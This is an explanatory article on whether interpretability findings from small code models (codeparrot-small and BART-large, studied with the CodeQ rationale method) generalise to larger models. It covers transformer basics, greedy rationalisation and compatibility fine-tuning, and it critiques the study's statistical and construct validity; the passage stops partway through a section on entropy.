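# Whether interpretability findings from small code models hold for larger open models

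## Small code models and the question of generalising from them

Language models that write computer code range from around a hundred million parameters (adjustable numbers) to hundreds of billions. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces the output it does. Such research on code models often studies small ones, because they take little compute to run and researchers can download, inspect and retrain them. Whether findings about small code models also hold for large ones is still an open question, and it matters in practice because the programmers who would benefit from the explanations mostly use much larger models.

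Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) introduced CodeQ, a method for tracing a code model's predictions back to the kinds of code they rest on, in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*. They applied it to two models they call "mid-scale": codeparrot-small, with 110 million parameters, and BART-large, with 400 million. Both are small by 2026 standards. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put all models below one billion parameters in the lowest of three size classes when advising on tools.

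### How a transformer predicts code

A code model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. Take an unfinished Python function:

```
def area(width, height):
    return width *
```

The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and a good model puts most of that probability on `height`. To write a whole program, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a program of T tokens is thus a product of single predictions, each one conditional on everything to its left:

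P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Nearly all current code models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a vector, its hidden state, and updates that vector layer by layer. Each layer has two parts:

- Attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head compares a "query" vector computed from that token with a "key" vector from each token it can draw on, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. It then adds a mix of those tokens' "value" vectors, in those proportions, to the hidden state.
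- A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each hidden state separately, with no exchange between tokens.

The attention heads and the MLP in each layer add their output to the hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Barez and colleagues describe this additive structure as central to interpretability work because it lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from individual components. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

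Transformers come in three architectures, which differ in the tokens that an attention head can draw on. In a decoder-only model such as codeparrot-small, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so the model can generate text. In an encoder-only model such as CodeBERT, each token draws on the tokens on both sides. This suits tasks such as judging whether finished code contains a defect, but the model has no natural way to write a program from left to right. In an encoder-decoder model such as BART-large, the encoder processes the whole input in both directions, and the decoder writes the output token by token, drawing on the encoder's hidden states and its own earlier output. Khati and colleagues gave BART-large a Java method and had it generate a test for that method. An explanation of a token in codeparrot-small can therefore refer only to what precedes it in a single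 sequence, while an explanation of an output token in BART-large can refer to both the input text and the output written so far.

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it uses in its calculations. Most of this training is pretraining, in which the model predicts tokens across a very large body of text, such as the 180 gigabytes of Python used for the largest CodeParrot model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training data are public.

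Code models of the same size can differ in how they were trained, so a finding about one may not hold for another. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, came with two 124-million-parameter versions of a model called CodeGPT. They share an architecture and a code corpus, but one began from random weights and the other from GPT-2, which had already been trained on English text.

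### What counts as evidence about a model

Researchers have several ways of asking why the model above predicts `height`, and they give different kinds of answer.

Input attribution methods, such as CodeQ, estimate which input tokens most influence the output. If deleting `height` from the function's first line makes the model much less likely to predict `height` later, that word influenced the prediction. Attribution does not explain how the model used the word, and Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

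Attention analysis examines the weights that attention heads assign to tokens. It might show, for example, that one head puts most of its weight on the parameter list when the model processes the multiplication sign. Researchers have disputed for years whether such weights explain a prediction or only correlate with it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to test whether some property, such as whether a token is a function parameter, can be predicted from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

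A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. To establish one, researchers switch off or replace the activity of particular heads and MLPs and measure how the prediction changes. This supports a causal claim, though usually for one narrow task. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the frequent failure of circuits to generalise across tasks, domains or models as a motive for its work on code.

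A direction is a vector in a model's hidden-state space that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. Researchers can add it to the hidden states while the model runs and check whether the output changes as expected. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied this test to directions related to program validity.

### Method transfer and finding transfer

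"The result extends to larger models" can refer to method transfer or finding transfer. Method transfer means that researchers can run the technique on another model and get valid results there, while finding transfer means that a claim established for one model is also true of another. Khati and colleagues claim method transfer when they write that CodeQ applies to any autoregressive transformer (one that generates each token from the tokens before it) with a softmax output. That claim could be correct even if every number they measured came out differently in a larger model.

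Being able to run a method on a larger model also doesn't show that the method transfers to it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some attribution methods are insensitive to the parameters of the model they supposedly explain. Such a method could produce plausible results for a model of any size, but those results would provide little information about the model.

People who agree that a finding "holds" in a larger model may mean different things, so finding transfer needs dividing further. The weakest claim is that the same pattern exists in both models. A claim about strength adds that the pattern is equally pronounced, and a claim about place adds that it sits in the same layers or components. Strength and place both presuppose existence, but neither implies the other. Suppose attribution to input tokens shows that a small model relies on indentation three times as much as on the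 conditions of `if` statements. A larger model that relies on indentation only slightly more than on the conditions would confirm the existence claim and refute the strength claim. The comparison would not test the claim about place, because this kind of attribution does not show where inside the model the computation happens.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five respects in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another: its function, when it develops during training, its position, its relations to other components, and its geometry in the space of weights or activations. Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on a very simple component, the attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token. He used Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, all trained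 on the same data. They form a size series, a family of models trained alike and differing mainly in size. For each size he had nine versions that differed only in their random seed, which among other things fixes the starting weights. He ran English stories through sixteen checkpoints of each version and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

On existence the result is clear. Such heads formed at all four sizes, and at nearly the same time, after about a thousand training steps or two billion tokens. Strength did not carry over: the larger the model, the higher the peak of previous-token attention. Place was the least stable. In the 14-million-parameter model the heads tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, so even two training runs of the same model at the same size could disagree. (Across sizes one also has to choose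 between absolute position, such as layer 6, and relative position, such as halfway up, because larger models usually have more layers.)

Trott deliberately chose an easy case, and he measured where the heads attend without testing what they contribute to predictions. The text was English, and a model with 410 million parameters is still small. Even so, one of the most basic mechanisms a language model can have passed only the weakest of the three tests without qualification.

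### Why size might change a finding, and why it might not

There are four reasons to doubt that a finding from a small model will hold in a larger one, and two reasons to doubt it less. All six are hypotheses, and each suggests an observation that would count for or against it.

Larger models may have new abilities. If a small model cannot follow the logic of a nested loop, researchers will find no mechanism for it there, and the model may rely on surface features only because it lacks that ability. If new abilities change findings, then findings should change where performance changes, and parameter count is only a rough guide to performance. *Stochastic Code Generation* (2023) reports scores for two CodeParrot models on programming problems. With one attempt per problem, the 110-million-parameter model solved 3.80% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 3.58%. With a hundred attempts,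 they solved 12.78% and 14.96%. The larger model has nearly fourteen times as many parameters but performed little better, so comparing the two would be a weak test of how new abilities affect a finding.

A job that one attention head does in a small model might be spread over a dozen in a large one. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022), a survey, lists CodeGPT with 144 heads (12 layers of 12) and the largest CodeParrot with 1,200 (48 layers of 25). Barez and colleagues name distributed computation as one reason why mechanistic analysis scales poorly. If this is right, switching off any single head should matter less as models grow. Findings about particular heads could then fail to hold in larger models, even if findings about input tokens still hold.

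A larger model can also memorise and reproduce more of its training data. When it completes a memorised file, its predictions may depend mainly on tokens that identify the file, such as an unusual function name or a licence header, and hardly at all on the grammar of the code. If so, explanations for code from the training set should differ from explanations for newly written code, and the difference should grow with model size.

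Differences in training data and methods are possibly the most troublesome reason that findings from small code models may not hold for larger ones, because larger models are rarely just enlarged copies of smaller ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) compares CodeParrot, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with OpenAI's Codex, which has 12 billion. CodeParrot was trained from scratch and learned its English from code comments, whereas Codex started from GPT-3 and inherited its English. If the two respond differently to a comment, that comparison can't show whether size is the cause. Data can matter a great deal even when models are nearly the same size. *Evaluating How Fine-tuning on Bimodal Data Effects Code Generation* (2022) reports that CodeParrot with 110 million parameters, trained only on GitHub code, solved 3.80% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark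 at the first attempt, while GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters and trained on a broad mixture of text, solved 0.83%. A series of models that differ mainly in size provides strong evidence because it removes most of this confusion.

However, generative models of every size have much the same objective. Pretraining rewards both codeparrot-small and a model a thousand times larger for assigning high probability to the token that comes next. Mechanisms that directly serve this objective should therefore appear at any size. Trott picked previous-token heads partly for this reason, since the preceding token is obviously useful for guessing the next. There is much less reason to expect this of patterns that researchers define in human terms, such as "attention to program logic", because the objective doesn't include them.

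Code also has the same regularities whichever model is trained on it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence*, trace the field back to the idea of "software naturalness", which holds that programs, like human languages, are repetitive and predictable enough to model statistically. An `if` statement in Python needs a condition, a colon and an indented block, whatever the size of the model. On this view, findings about syntax should be more likely to hold for larger models than findings about, say, how a model handles one project's conventions.

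Researchers disagree about how far shared objectives and shared data push models towards the same internals. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models arrive at similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, where the internal representations themselves converge. They find decent support for the weak version and less for the strong one, which is usually measured in ways that have proved fragile. In Trott's data, the timing of previous-token attention matched more closely between models of different sizes when the models were larger. If convergence does grow with size, a finding might generalise fairly well from a model of 7 billion parameters to one of 70 billion, but rather poorly from one of 110 million to either.

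## How CodeQ explains codeparrot-small and BART-large

For each token a code model generates, CodeQ looks for a small set of input tokens that is enough to make the model predict that token. It then sorts the tokens in these sets into programming categories, such as conditionals, loops and indentation, and combines the results over thousands of generated programs. Khati and colleagues call the combined result a global explanation because it describes a model's behaviour across a collection of prompts, whereas most attribution methods explain one prediction at a time.

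Such a set of tokens is called a rationale. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), Vafa, Blei and colleagues developed the procedure for finding rationales and tested it on English text and German-English translation. Khati and colleagues applied it to code and added the categories and the aggregation.

### The two models

Khati and colleagues had codeparrot-small complete Python functions. The model uses the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but was trained only on Python. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so no rationale can reach further back than that. Its model card, Hugging Face's *CodeParrot (small)*, lists about 29 billion training tokens and 110 million parameters, and the CodeQ paper gives the same parameter count. The figure of 125 million parameters that also circulates probably comes from GPT-2's own vocabulary. That vocabulary is larger than the one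 in a sibling model, Hugging Face's *codeparrot-small-multi*, and would add about 13 million parameters to a model with these dimensions.

BART-large wrote unit tests in Java. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one method, called the focal method, and checks the result. The input includes the focal method and can include other parts of its class, such as the constructor (the code that creates an object) and the fields (the variables an object holds).

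### Finding a rationale

Vafa and colleagues define the best rationale for a token w_t as the smallest set S of earlier positions from which the model would still predict w_t:

minimise |S| subject to argmax_w P(w | w_S) = w_t

Here w_S stands for the tokens at the positions in S, and argmax_w for the token the model gives the highest probability. The condition makes the rationale sufficient, meaning that the model would make the same prediction from these tokens alone. Minimising the rationale's size keeps it short enough to read.

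Finding the smallest set exactly is impractical, because a context of 16 tokens already has 65,536 subsets and every further token doubles the number. Greedy rationalisation approximates it by adding one token at a time:

r₀ = ∅

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ ∪ {j*}, where j* = argmax_j P(w_t | w_S) with S = rₖ ∪ {j}

At each step, the algorithm tries every earlier token that is not yet in the rationale and adds the one that makes the target most probable. It stops as soon as the target is the model's top prediction. It requires only the model's output probabilities, not gradients or attention weights.

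Take this unfinished function, in which the model has just produced `else`:

```
def sign(x):
    if x > 0:
        return 1
    else
```

If each line break and the indentation after it count as one token, 16 tokens come before `else`. The formula starts from an empty set, but a transformer computes its next prediction from the hidden state of the last token, so in practice Vafa and colleagues start every rationale with that token. Here, that token is the line break and indentation directly before `else`. Suppose the model gives `else` a probability of 0.02 from this token alone. The table shows invented probabilities of `else` for some of the tokens the algorithm would try adding next.

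| Token tried | Step 1: added to the indentation | Step 2: added to the indentation and `if` |
|---|---|---|
| `if` | 0.21 | already included |
| `return` | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| `:` after the condition | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| `0` | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| `x` in the condition | 0.02 | 0.22 |

In step 1, adding `if` raises the probability of `else` the most, so `if` joins the rationale. Another token is still more probable, say `return` with 0.35, so the search continues. In step 2, adding `return` raises `else` to 0.52. Since this is more than half, no other token can be more probable, and the search ends after 29 trial predictions (15 in the first step and 14 in the second). The rationale is the indentation, `if` and `return`. It leaves out the condition `x > 0`, which makes sense because `else` can follow an `if` whatever the condition is.

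A rationale is enough for the prediction, but a token missing from it may still influence the model, because Vafa and colleagues look for only one sufficient set and code is full of redundant cues. The colon after the condition, for example, also suggests a conditional, and a different set containing it might have worked just as well. Their method also always includes the token directly before the target, however little it contributes. At the start of an indented Python line, that token is whitespace. If CodeQ does the same, part of the prominence of indentation in its results comes from the procedure.

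The greedy search approximates the shortest rationale well. Vafa and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on 40 English prompts whose shortest rationale had at most six tokens. Greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones, while adding tokens in the order suggested by attention weights or gradients produced rationales 2.6 to 7.4 times as long as the shortest.

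### Why the model needs fine-tuning first

The search above requires the model to predict what follows an `if`, a gap, and some indentation. Ordinary training never includes input with gaps, so the prediction may not make sense.

There is a correct answer in principle. When a token is missing, the model should average over everything that could stand in its place, weighting each possibility by its probability. For a sequence of three tokens with the second one missing:

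P(w₃ | w₁) = Σₖ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂ = k) × f(w₂ = k | w₁)

Here f is the model's prediction from a complete context, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a dozen missing tokens, the sum has far too many terms to compute. Leaving the tokens out and using the model's prediction takes little compute, but the result may be far from the correct value. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, when GPT-2 received only the word "the", placed anywhere but at the start of the sequence, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again.

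In CodeQ, a model is compatible if its predictions from partial inputs agree with its predictions from full ones. A short round of fine-tuning makes the model compatible. The training hides some of the input tokens at random (word dropout), and the model learns to predict the next token from the rest.

The number of tokens hidden during training matters. If every subset of a 1,024-token context is equally likely, 99% of the training examples will contain between 464 and 560 tokens, and almost none will be as short as the contexts greedy search depends on, which have fewer than ten. For GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, Vafa and colleagues therefore left half of the examples complete. For each of the others, they drew a random length and then a random subset of that length.

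Khati and colleagues fine-tuned codeparrot-small for 60,000 steps on the Python dataset it was originally trained on, with a word dropout rate of 0.5. The rate could mean that half of the examples lose tokens, as in the GPT-2 recipe, or that each token has a 50% chance of being dropped, as in a smaller experiment by Vafa and colleagues. Anyone repeating the study would need to know which, because under the second reading the model would see very few short contexts. The fine-tuned weights are public as Semeru Lab's *compatible-codeparrot-small*.

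### Whether the fine-tuning changes the model

CodeQ explains the fine-tuned copy of a model, so its findings apply to the original only if the two work in much the same way. Vafa and colleagues checked whether the copy still performs as well on complete inputs. For GPT-2 Large, perplexity fell from 18.3 to 17.1 after fine-tuning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They do not claim this as a real improvement, and suspect that their test text was closer to the fine-tuning text than to GPT-2's original training data. A translation model with 40 million parameters scored 34.8 both before and after fine-tuning on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

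These results show that the fine-tuning doesn't harm average performance, but not that the copy reaches its predictions in the same way. In another experiment in the same paper, Vafa and colleagues built a toy language in which 17 random binary digits precede an equals sign, and the final symbol is whichever digit occurred more often. They trained one small model normally and another with word dropout. Both had a perplexity of 1.8 on complete strings. When the input contained only some of the digits, the normally trained model was far too confident about the final symbol, while the model trained with word dropout gave sensibly cautious probabilities. Word dropout was meant to produce this difference, but the difference also means that equal perplexity is weak evidence that two models work the same way internally.

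Vafa and colleagues tested the rationales more directly. They wrote prompts in which the final word depends on a much earlier one, with an irrelevant sentence in between. In one prompt, a traveller lands in Japan, the text mentions a dream about a grandmother, and the model then has to name the capital. They ran greedy rationalisation on GPT-2 Large with and without the fine-tuning.

| Greedy rationales of GPT-2 Large | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
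|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Contain the word that determines the answer | 100% | 100% |
| Contain nothing from the irrelevant sentence | 30% | 43% |

Fine-tuning nearly halved the length of the rationales, probably because the original model handles gaps in its input badly and needs more tokens to recover the right prediction. If so, the shorter rationales describe both models better. This comparison cannot rule out that fine-tuning also changed which tokens the model uses. But every rationale contained the crucial word both before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that any such change was not large.

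Even after fine-tuning, 57% of the greedy rationales contained at least one token from the irrelevant sentence. Rationales based on attention weights or gradients did much worse, at 87% or more. Still, an apparently meaningless token in a CodeQ rationale may reflect noise in the method rather than something the model relies on.

### From tokens to categories

For a generated program, Khati and colleagues arrange the rationales in a matrix with source tokens along one side and target tokens along the other. Each cell contains an estimated probability linking a source token to a target token. On the natural reading, the `else` column in the example above would contain 0.21 in the `if` row and 0.52 in the `return` row, which are the probabilities of `else` when each token was added to the rationale.

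Such a matrix is hard to read, partly because programmers don't think in the model's tokens. The name `readFile`, for instance, may consist of the tokens `read` and `File`. CodeQ therefore runs the code through tree-sitter, a parser that produces a syntax tree, and labels each token with a category based on its place in the tree. Both halves of `readFile` become "identifier". In the worked example, `if` becomes "conditional", and the other two tokens become "return" and "indentation". CodeQ also uses NLTK, a language toolkit, to label the English words in comments, strings and names with grammatical categories such as noun or pronoun.

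After this step, the matrix has one row and one column per category instead of per token. For example, one cell links conditionals in the source to operators in the target. Grouping discards the order of the tokens, so the matrix cannot show whether the model relied on the nearest conditional or on one forty lines earlier.

Finally, CodeQ combines the matrices of many programs with a summary function that the user chooses, such as the mean, median or maximum. Khati and colleagues display the results as heatmaps of which categories influence which, charts of how often each category occurs in rationales, and plots of the probability distributions. They can also merge the categories into two groups, programming language and natural language.

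The labels depend on how the parser classifies the text. An English description before a function is not valid Python, so the parser classed such descriptions as errors, according to an earlier version of the paper. When the researchers separated the descriptions and labelled them as natural language, the overall distribution of categories hardly changed.

### What codeparrot-small relied on

For the main experiment, Khati and colleagues collected about 50,000 Python snippets that had appeared in popular GitHub repositories between January 2022 and January 2023. From these they built four sets of 100 prompts. Depending on the set, a prompt contains a function's signature (the line with its name and parameters), an English description of what it should do, the first part of its body, or some combination of these. They ran 30 trials per prompt, generating 3,000 sequences per set and 12,000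 in total. Because these sequences come from only 400 prompts, they amount to far fewer than 12,000 independent observations.

Individual tokens scored very low, with a median probability below 0.012 in the token-level matrices. When tokens were grouped by category, the medians for most programming categories were between 0.06 and 0.07, about six times as high. Khati and colleagues conclude that the model draws broadly on its context instead of depending on a few decisive tokens, and that grouping by category reveals a pattern too weak to see in single tokens.

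They support this with a measurement of Shannon entropy, which expresses how unpredictable a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has three. Each extra bit corresponds to twice as many equally likely outcomes.

| Contents of the prompt | Entropy by token (bits) | Entropy by category (bits) | Change |
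|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and start of the body | 18.18 | 9.74 | −46.4% |
| Description, signature and start of the body | 20.83 | 9.95 | −52.2% |
| Description and signature | 20.89 | 9.98 | −52.2% |
| Description only | 19.82 | 9.93 | −49.9% |

The abstract describes this as a reduction of over 50%, which is true for two of the four sets and very nearly true for a third. Khati and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the categories capture real structure in the model's behaviour, although no way of merging outcomes can raise entropy.

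The finding that has drawn the most attention is how often each category appears in rationales. "Structural" was the most frequent, averaging about 1.19 million occurrences across the trials, followed by "statements" with about 469,000 and "expression" with about 341,000. In an earlier version of the paper, indentation and punctuation were also among the most frequent categories. The researchers called these rationales "meaningless" and contrasted them with rarer "meaningful" ones, such as conditionals, Boolean values and assertions. From this they conclude that codeparrot-small relies more on shallow syntactic cues than on the logic of the program.

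The earlier version reports no clear correlation between how often a category appeared and how high its probabilities were. The most frequent categories had slightly lower probabilities, with three quarters of their values at or below 0.05 and none above 0.079, compared with 0.064 and 0.144 for the less frequent categories. The statement "The model relies on indentation more than on conditionals" is therefore accurate about how often each appears in a rationale, but it does not follow that an individual indentation token influences a prediction more than an individual `if`.

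The heatmaps show that some categories influence themselves. For example, loops in the prompt contribute to loops in the output. Khati and colleagues also report that the pattern changes with the prompt, and that the model uses natural language more when the context includes it. This last finding seems less settled than the rest, because they concluded in the earlier version that the generated code showed no overall dependence on natural language, which they attributed to the model being trained only on code.

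### What BART-large relied on

CodeQ explains BART-large in much the same way, but at each step the greedy search can add a token from either the input text or the output generated so far, whichever raises the target's probability more.

Khati and colleagues applied this to 1,000 Java samples from Methods2Test, a dataset that pairs methods with the tests programmers wrote for them. They based the categories on parts of the surrounding class, such as the focal method, the constructor and the fields, instead of on the syntax tree. The focal method had an average influence of 0.5 on the generated tests.

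The result shows that BART-large draws on the focal method, which is the right part of the file to use because a test has to call the method and check what it returns. The value is not comparable to the much lower one for codeparrot-small, about 0.07, because a focal method is a whole block of code with its name, parameters and logic, while a category such as "operators" covers one type of token scattered through a program. The categories used for BART-large also can't show whether the model draws on the method's logic or its punctuation.

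### How the rationales compare with those of programmers

Khati and colleagues ran a survey to find out whether people's explanations of predictions would match those derived from the models. They approached 86 people with experience in programming and machine learning, received 43 completed responses and kept 37, from 15 researchers and 22 developers or students. Each participant looked at five Python completions by codeparrot-small and five Java tests by BART-large, and marked the input tokens they considered responsible for a prediction. Eight of the ten examples contained wrong predictions, because the researchers wanted to cover different kinds of error, so the answers mostly show how people explain a model's mistakes.

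The researchers compared the marked tokens with the models' rationales using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens two sets share divided by the number of tokens that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In the worked example, the model's rationale was the indentation, `if` and `return`. If a programmer had marked `if`, `x`, `>` and `0`, the two sets would share one of six distinct tokens, for a similarity of 0.17.

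In the survey, the average overlap score was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. At those scores, two sets of ten tokens would share between one and two tokens for code completion and almost five for test generation. Khati and colleagues describe both results as a substantial misalignment between the models and human reasoning.

Results from Vafa and colleagues help in judging how low these values are. They used the same measure, under the name intersection over union, on 107 English passages. For each passage, one volunteer ranked the words by how much they helped in guessing the last word, and another saw them in that order until the guess was right. The words revealed by then formed the human rationale. Greedy rationales from GPT-2 Large scored 0.25 against the human rationales, the best result of any method tested. For translation, compared with human word alignments,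 the figure was 0.40.

Scores in such comparisons fall short partly because the sets differ in size. The greedy rationales for the English passages averaged 17.9 tokens, and the human ones 6.0 words. A set that contained everything in the human rationale but was three times as large would still score only about 0.33. Compared with that, the 0.306 for test generation looks ordinary, while the 0.074 for code completion is low. The tasks and the ways of collecting human rationales differed too much for a more exact comparison.

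Participants were more favourable when they could judge the models' rationales directly. They agreed with 53.6% of those for code completion and 62% of those for test generation, so people evidently accept reasons they would not have given themselves. Between 78% and 84% found CodeQ's explanations informative, but only 52% to 59% found the diagrams easy to read. The survey included no other explanation method for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the approval was for CodeQ in particular. The earlier version of the paper also reports that only 38% of participants thought the technique would be reliable for code generation tasks in general, while 40% were neutral.

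## What two models can show about others

Khati and colleagues anticipate the objection that their two models are small and answer it in their discussion of threats to validity. CodeQ needs weights that researchers can fine-tune, and running thirty trials per prompt takes a lot of computation, so they chose models that made both practical. They add that they set out to contribute a framework, not to compare models, and that they used codeparrot-small and BART-large to try it out. They also argue that the framework fits any autoregressive transformer with a softmax output, that larger open models keep appearing, and that general conclusions in empirical software engineering normally come from many complementary studies.

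This is a convincing defence of the method. Greedy rationalisation uses only a model's output probabilities, so the algorithm doesn't depend on the number of layers or parameters. The two models are also very different, so a technique that runs on both probably doesn't depend on one architecture, language or task. Vafa and colleagues had already run the same search on GPT-2 Large, which has more parameters than either model. Whether the compatibility fine-tuning works as well on a still larger model is an open question that researchers can test.

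But Khati and colleagues also make claims about how models reason, and the defence doesn't cover those. In the abstract, they are careful to attribute the preference for shallow syntax to codeparrot-small. In the introduction, they state the same result as "LLMs systematically rely on shallow syntactic patterns", and in the conclusion they credit LLMs in general with "complex, adaptive reasoning strategies". These broader claims imply that the findings transfer to other models, which the study doesn't support if its two models serve only to demonstrate a method.

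### One model, many prompts

External validity is how far a result holds beyond the models, data and people in a study. Comparing codeparrot-small with BART-large can't isolate the effect of size, because the two models also differ in nearly every other way.

| | codeparrot-small | BART-large |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 400 million |
| Architecture | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
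| Language | Python | Java |
| Task | Completing functions | Writing unit tests |
| Pretraining task | Predicting the next token | Restoring corrupted text |
| Word dropout in fine-tuning | Rate of 0.5 | Rate depends on input length |

If BART-large had turned out to rely less on punctuation, any row of this table could have been the reason.

The study's confidence intervals don't show whether its findings hold for other models. For prompts with a signature and the start of a body, codeparrot-small's rationales contained an average of 69,100 "structural" tokens per trial, with an interval from 67,600 to 70,600. The standard deviation across the 30 trials was 4,090, and taking 1.96 standard errors (4,090/√30 each) on either side of the average gives almost exactly the same interval. The interval therefore describes how far the average might move if someone ran codeparrot-small another 30 times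 on the same 100 prompts, and doesn't cover different prompts or a different model.

A little statistics shows why more trials can't make up for having one model. In a simple setup, a result averaged over M models, P prompts and T trials per prompt has the variance

σ²(model) / M + σ²(prompt) / P + σ²(trial) / (M × P × T)

where each σ is the typical variation from that source. Suppose the share of punctuation in rationales varies by 10 percentage points between models, 20 between prompts and 15 between trials. (These numbers are invented.) One model, 100 prompts and 30 trials give a variance of 100 + 4 + 0.075, so the standard error is 10.2 points, and nearly all of it comes from having a single model. With 300 trials it would still be 10.2. With ten models it would drop to 3.7.

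Nobody can estimate from a single model how much models differ, so the true standard error of a claim about "LLMs" based on one model is unknown. It may not be small, since in Trott's experiments changing only the random seed sometimes moved previous-token heads to another layer.

The trials also may not have been independent. In the BART-large experiment, Khati and colleagues report that each round made the generated tests shorter, with the average falling from 83 tokens to about 47 by the thirtieth trial. Repeated runs of one model on the same inputs should not show a trend like that. If something similar happened with codeparrot-small, its intervals are unreliable even for that model.

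CodeQ also explains a fine-tuned copy of a model rather than the released checkpoint, and a larger model would need its own copy. If 60,000 steps of fine-tuning accustomed a large model to gaps less thoroughly than a small one, the large model would need longer rationales, as GPT-2 Large did before its fine-tuning. The extra tokens would change the category counts, and readers could easily mistake that change for a difference in how large models process code.

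### Rare tokens and common ones

Construct validity is whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. The claim that codeparrot-small prefers syntax to logic comes from counting tokens in rationales. But loops are rarer than punctuation in code, so picking rationale tokens at random would also yield far more punctuation than loops.

To find out what a model prefers, one has to divide by what was available. Here is an invented example with a context of 1,000 tokens:

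| Category | Tokens in the context | Of these, in the rationale | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Loops | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Punctuation leads loops by twelve to one in raw count, but loops lead by more than three to one when each count is divided by the number of available tokens in its category. With real data, this division takes some care, because greedy search considers every earlier token for each target, so a token near the start of a program has more chances to be chosen than one near the end. It may be simpler to draw random rationales of the same lengths from the same contexts and see which categories appear more often in the real ones. Khati and colleagues report neither comparison, so the published tables don't show how a corrected ranking would come out.

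The count for a category is n × r, where n is the number of times the search could have picked one of its tokens and r is the rate at which it did. The code determines n, so only r carries information about the model. In codeparrot-small's rationales, punctuation outnumbers loops by about 140 to one (36,600 tokens per trial against 261). If the study were repeated on the same programs with a model a thousand times larger, n would be the same, so r for loops would have to rise 140-fold relative to r for punctuation before the ranking changed. The larger model could follow program logic far better than codeparrot-small does and still produce the same ranking. The finding would then appear to have transferred, but the ranking would mostly reflect how much more punctuation than loops Python code contains.

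The argument from accumulated studies has the same problem. Ten studies that counted tokens this way would probably produce similar results regardless of what their models were doing.

The median probabilities show the opposite pattern from the counts. They are 0.187 for exceptions, 0.104 for object-oriented terms and 0.092 for loops, but only 0.058 for punctuation. These medians don't establish that codeparrot-small relies on program logic. Exceptions appeared only about 43 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 52, so their median is based on very few tokens. Assertions, which are surely as much about program logic as loops are, scored just 0.036. The recorded value also seems to be the target's probability after each addition to the rationale. If so, the value for a token added late also reflects the tokens added before it.

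For BART-large, Khati and colleagues judge influence by probability. The focal method has the highest average at 0.5, followed by the method signature at 0.22 and the class at 0.14, while the fields are last at 0.006. By frequency, the fields rank first, with about 11,000 rationale tokens. Had they judged BART-large by frequency, as they did codeparrot-small, they would have had to conclude that it relies mainly on fields to write tests.

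The category labels are also a problem. The discussion uses "structural" and "statements" as the main evidence for shallow syntax, but the table of results lists both under semantic categories. The table lists operators as non-semantic, although the `>` in `if x > 0` is as much a part of the condition as the `if`. Under the table's own grouping, non-semantic programming tokens outnumber semantic ones by only about 1.4 to one. The largest category is "errors", which makes up 30% of all rationale tokens. These are pieces of text that the parser could not fit into a syntax tree. The code was probably incomplete or invalid, since this set of prompts contained no English descriptions. Indentation, the abstract's example of a shallow cue, has no row of its own.

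The claim about self-reliance is weaker still. Khati and colleagues write in the introduction that loops in the output depend mainly on loop-related tokens in the prompt, and they use loops as the example again when they generalise to LLMs in the conclusion. In their table of influences, for prompts with a signature and the start of a body, loop tokens have an influence of 0.069 on generated loops, compared with 0.088 for punctuation. In all four prompt sets, at least three other categories influence loops more than loops do. Assertions fit the claim much better, with a self-influence of 0.410 in the first set.

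Even where the pattern is real, it may come from how tokens are labeled. *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the study, attributed self-dependence to the step that maps tokens to categories, because a generated token and its rationale can fall into the same category. That explanation would apply to a model of any size.

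### What the entropy figures can show

Khati and colleagues take the fall in Shannon entropy as confirmation that the clearer signal is not a by-product of aggregation. But merging tokens can't raise entropy, whatever the categories. When every token belongs to exactly one category,

H(token) = H(category) + H(token | category)

The last term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the category is known, and it can't be negative.

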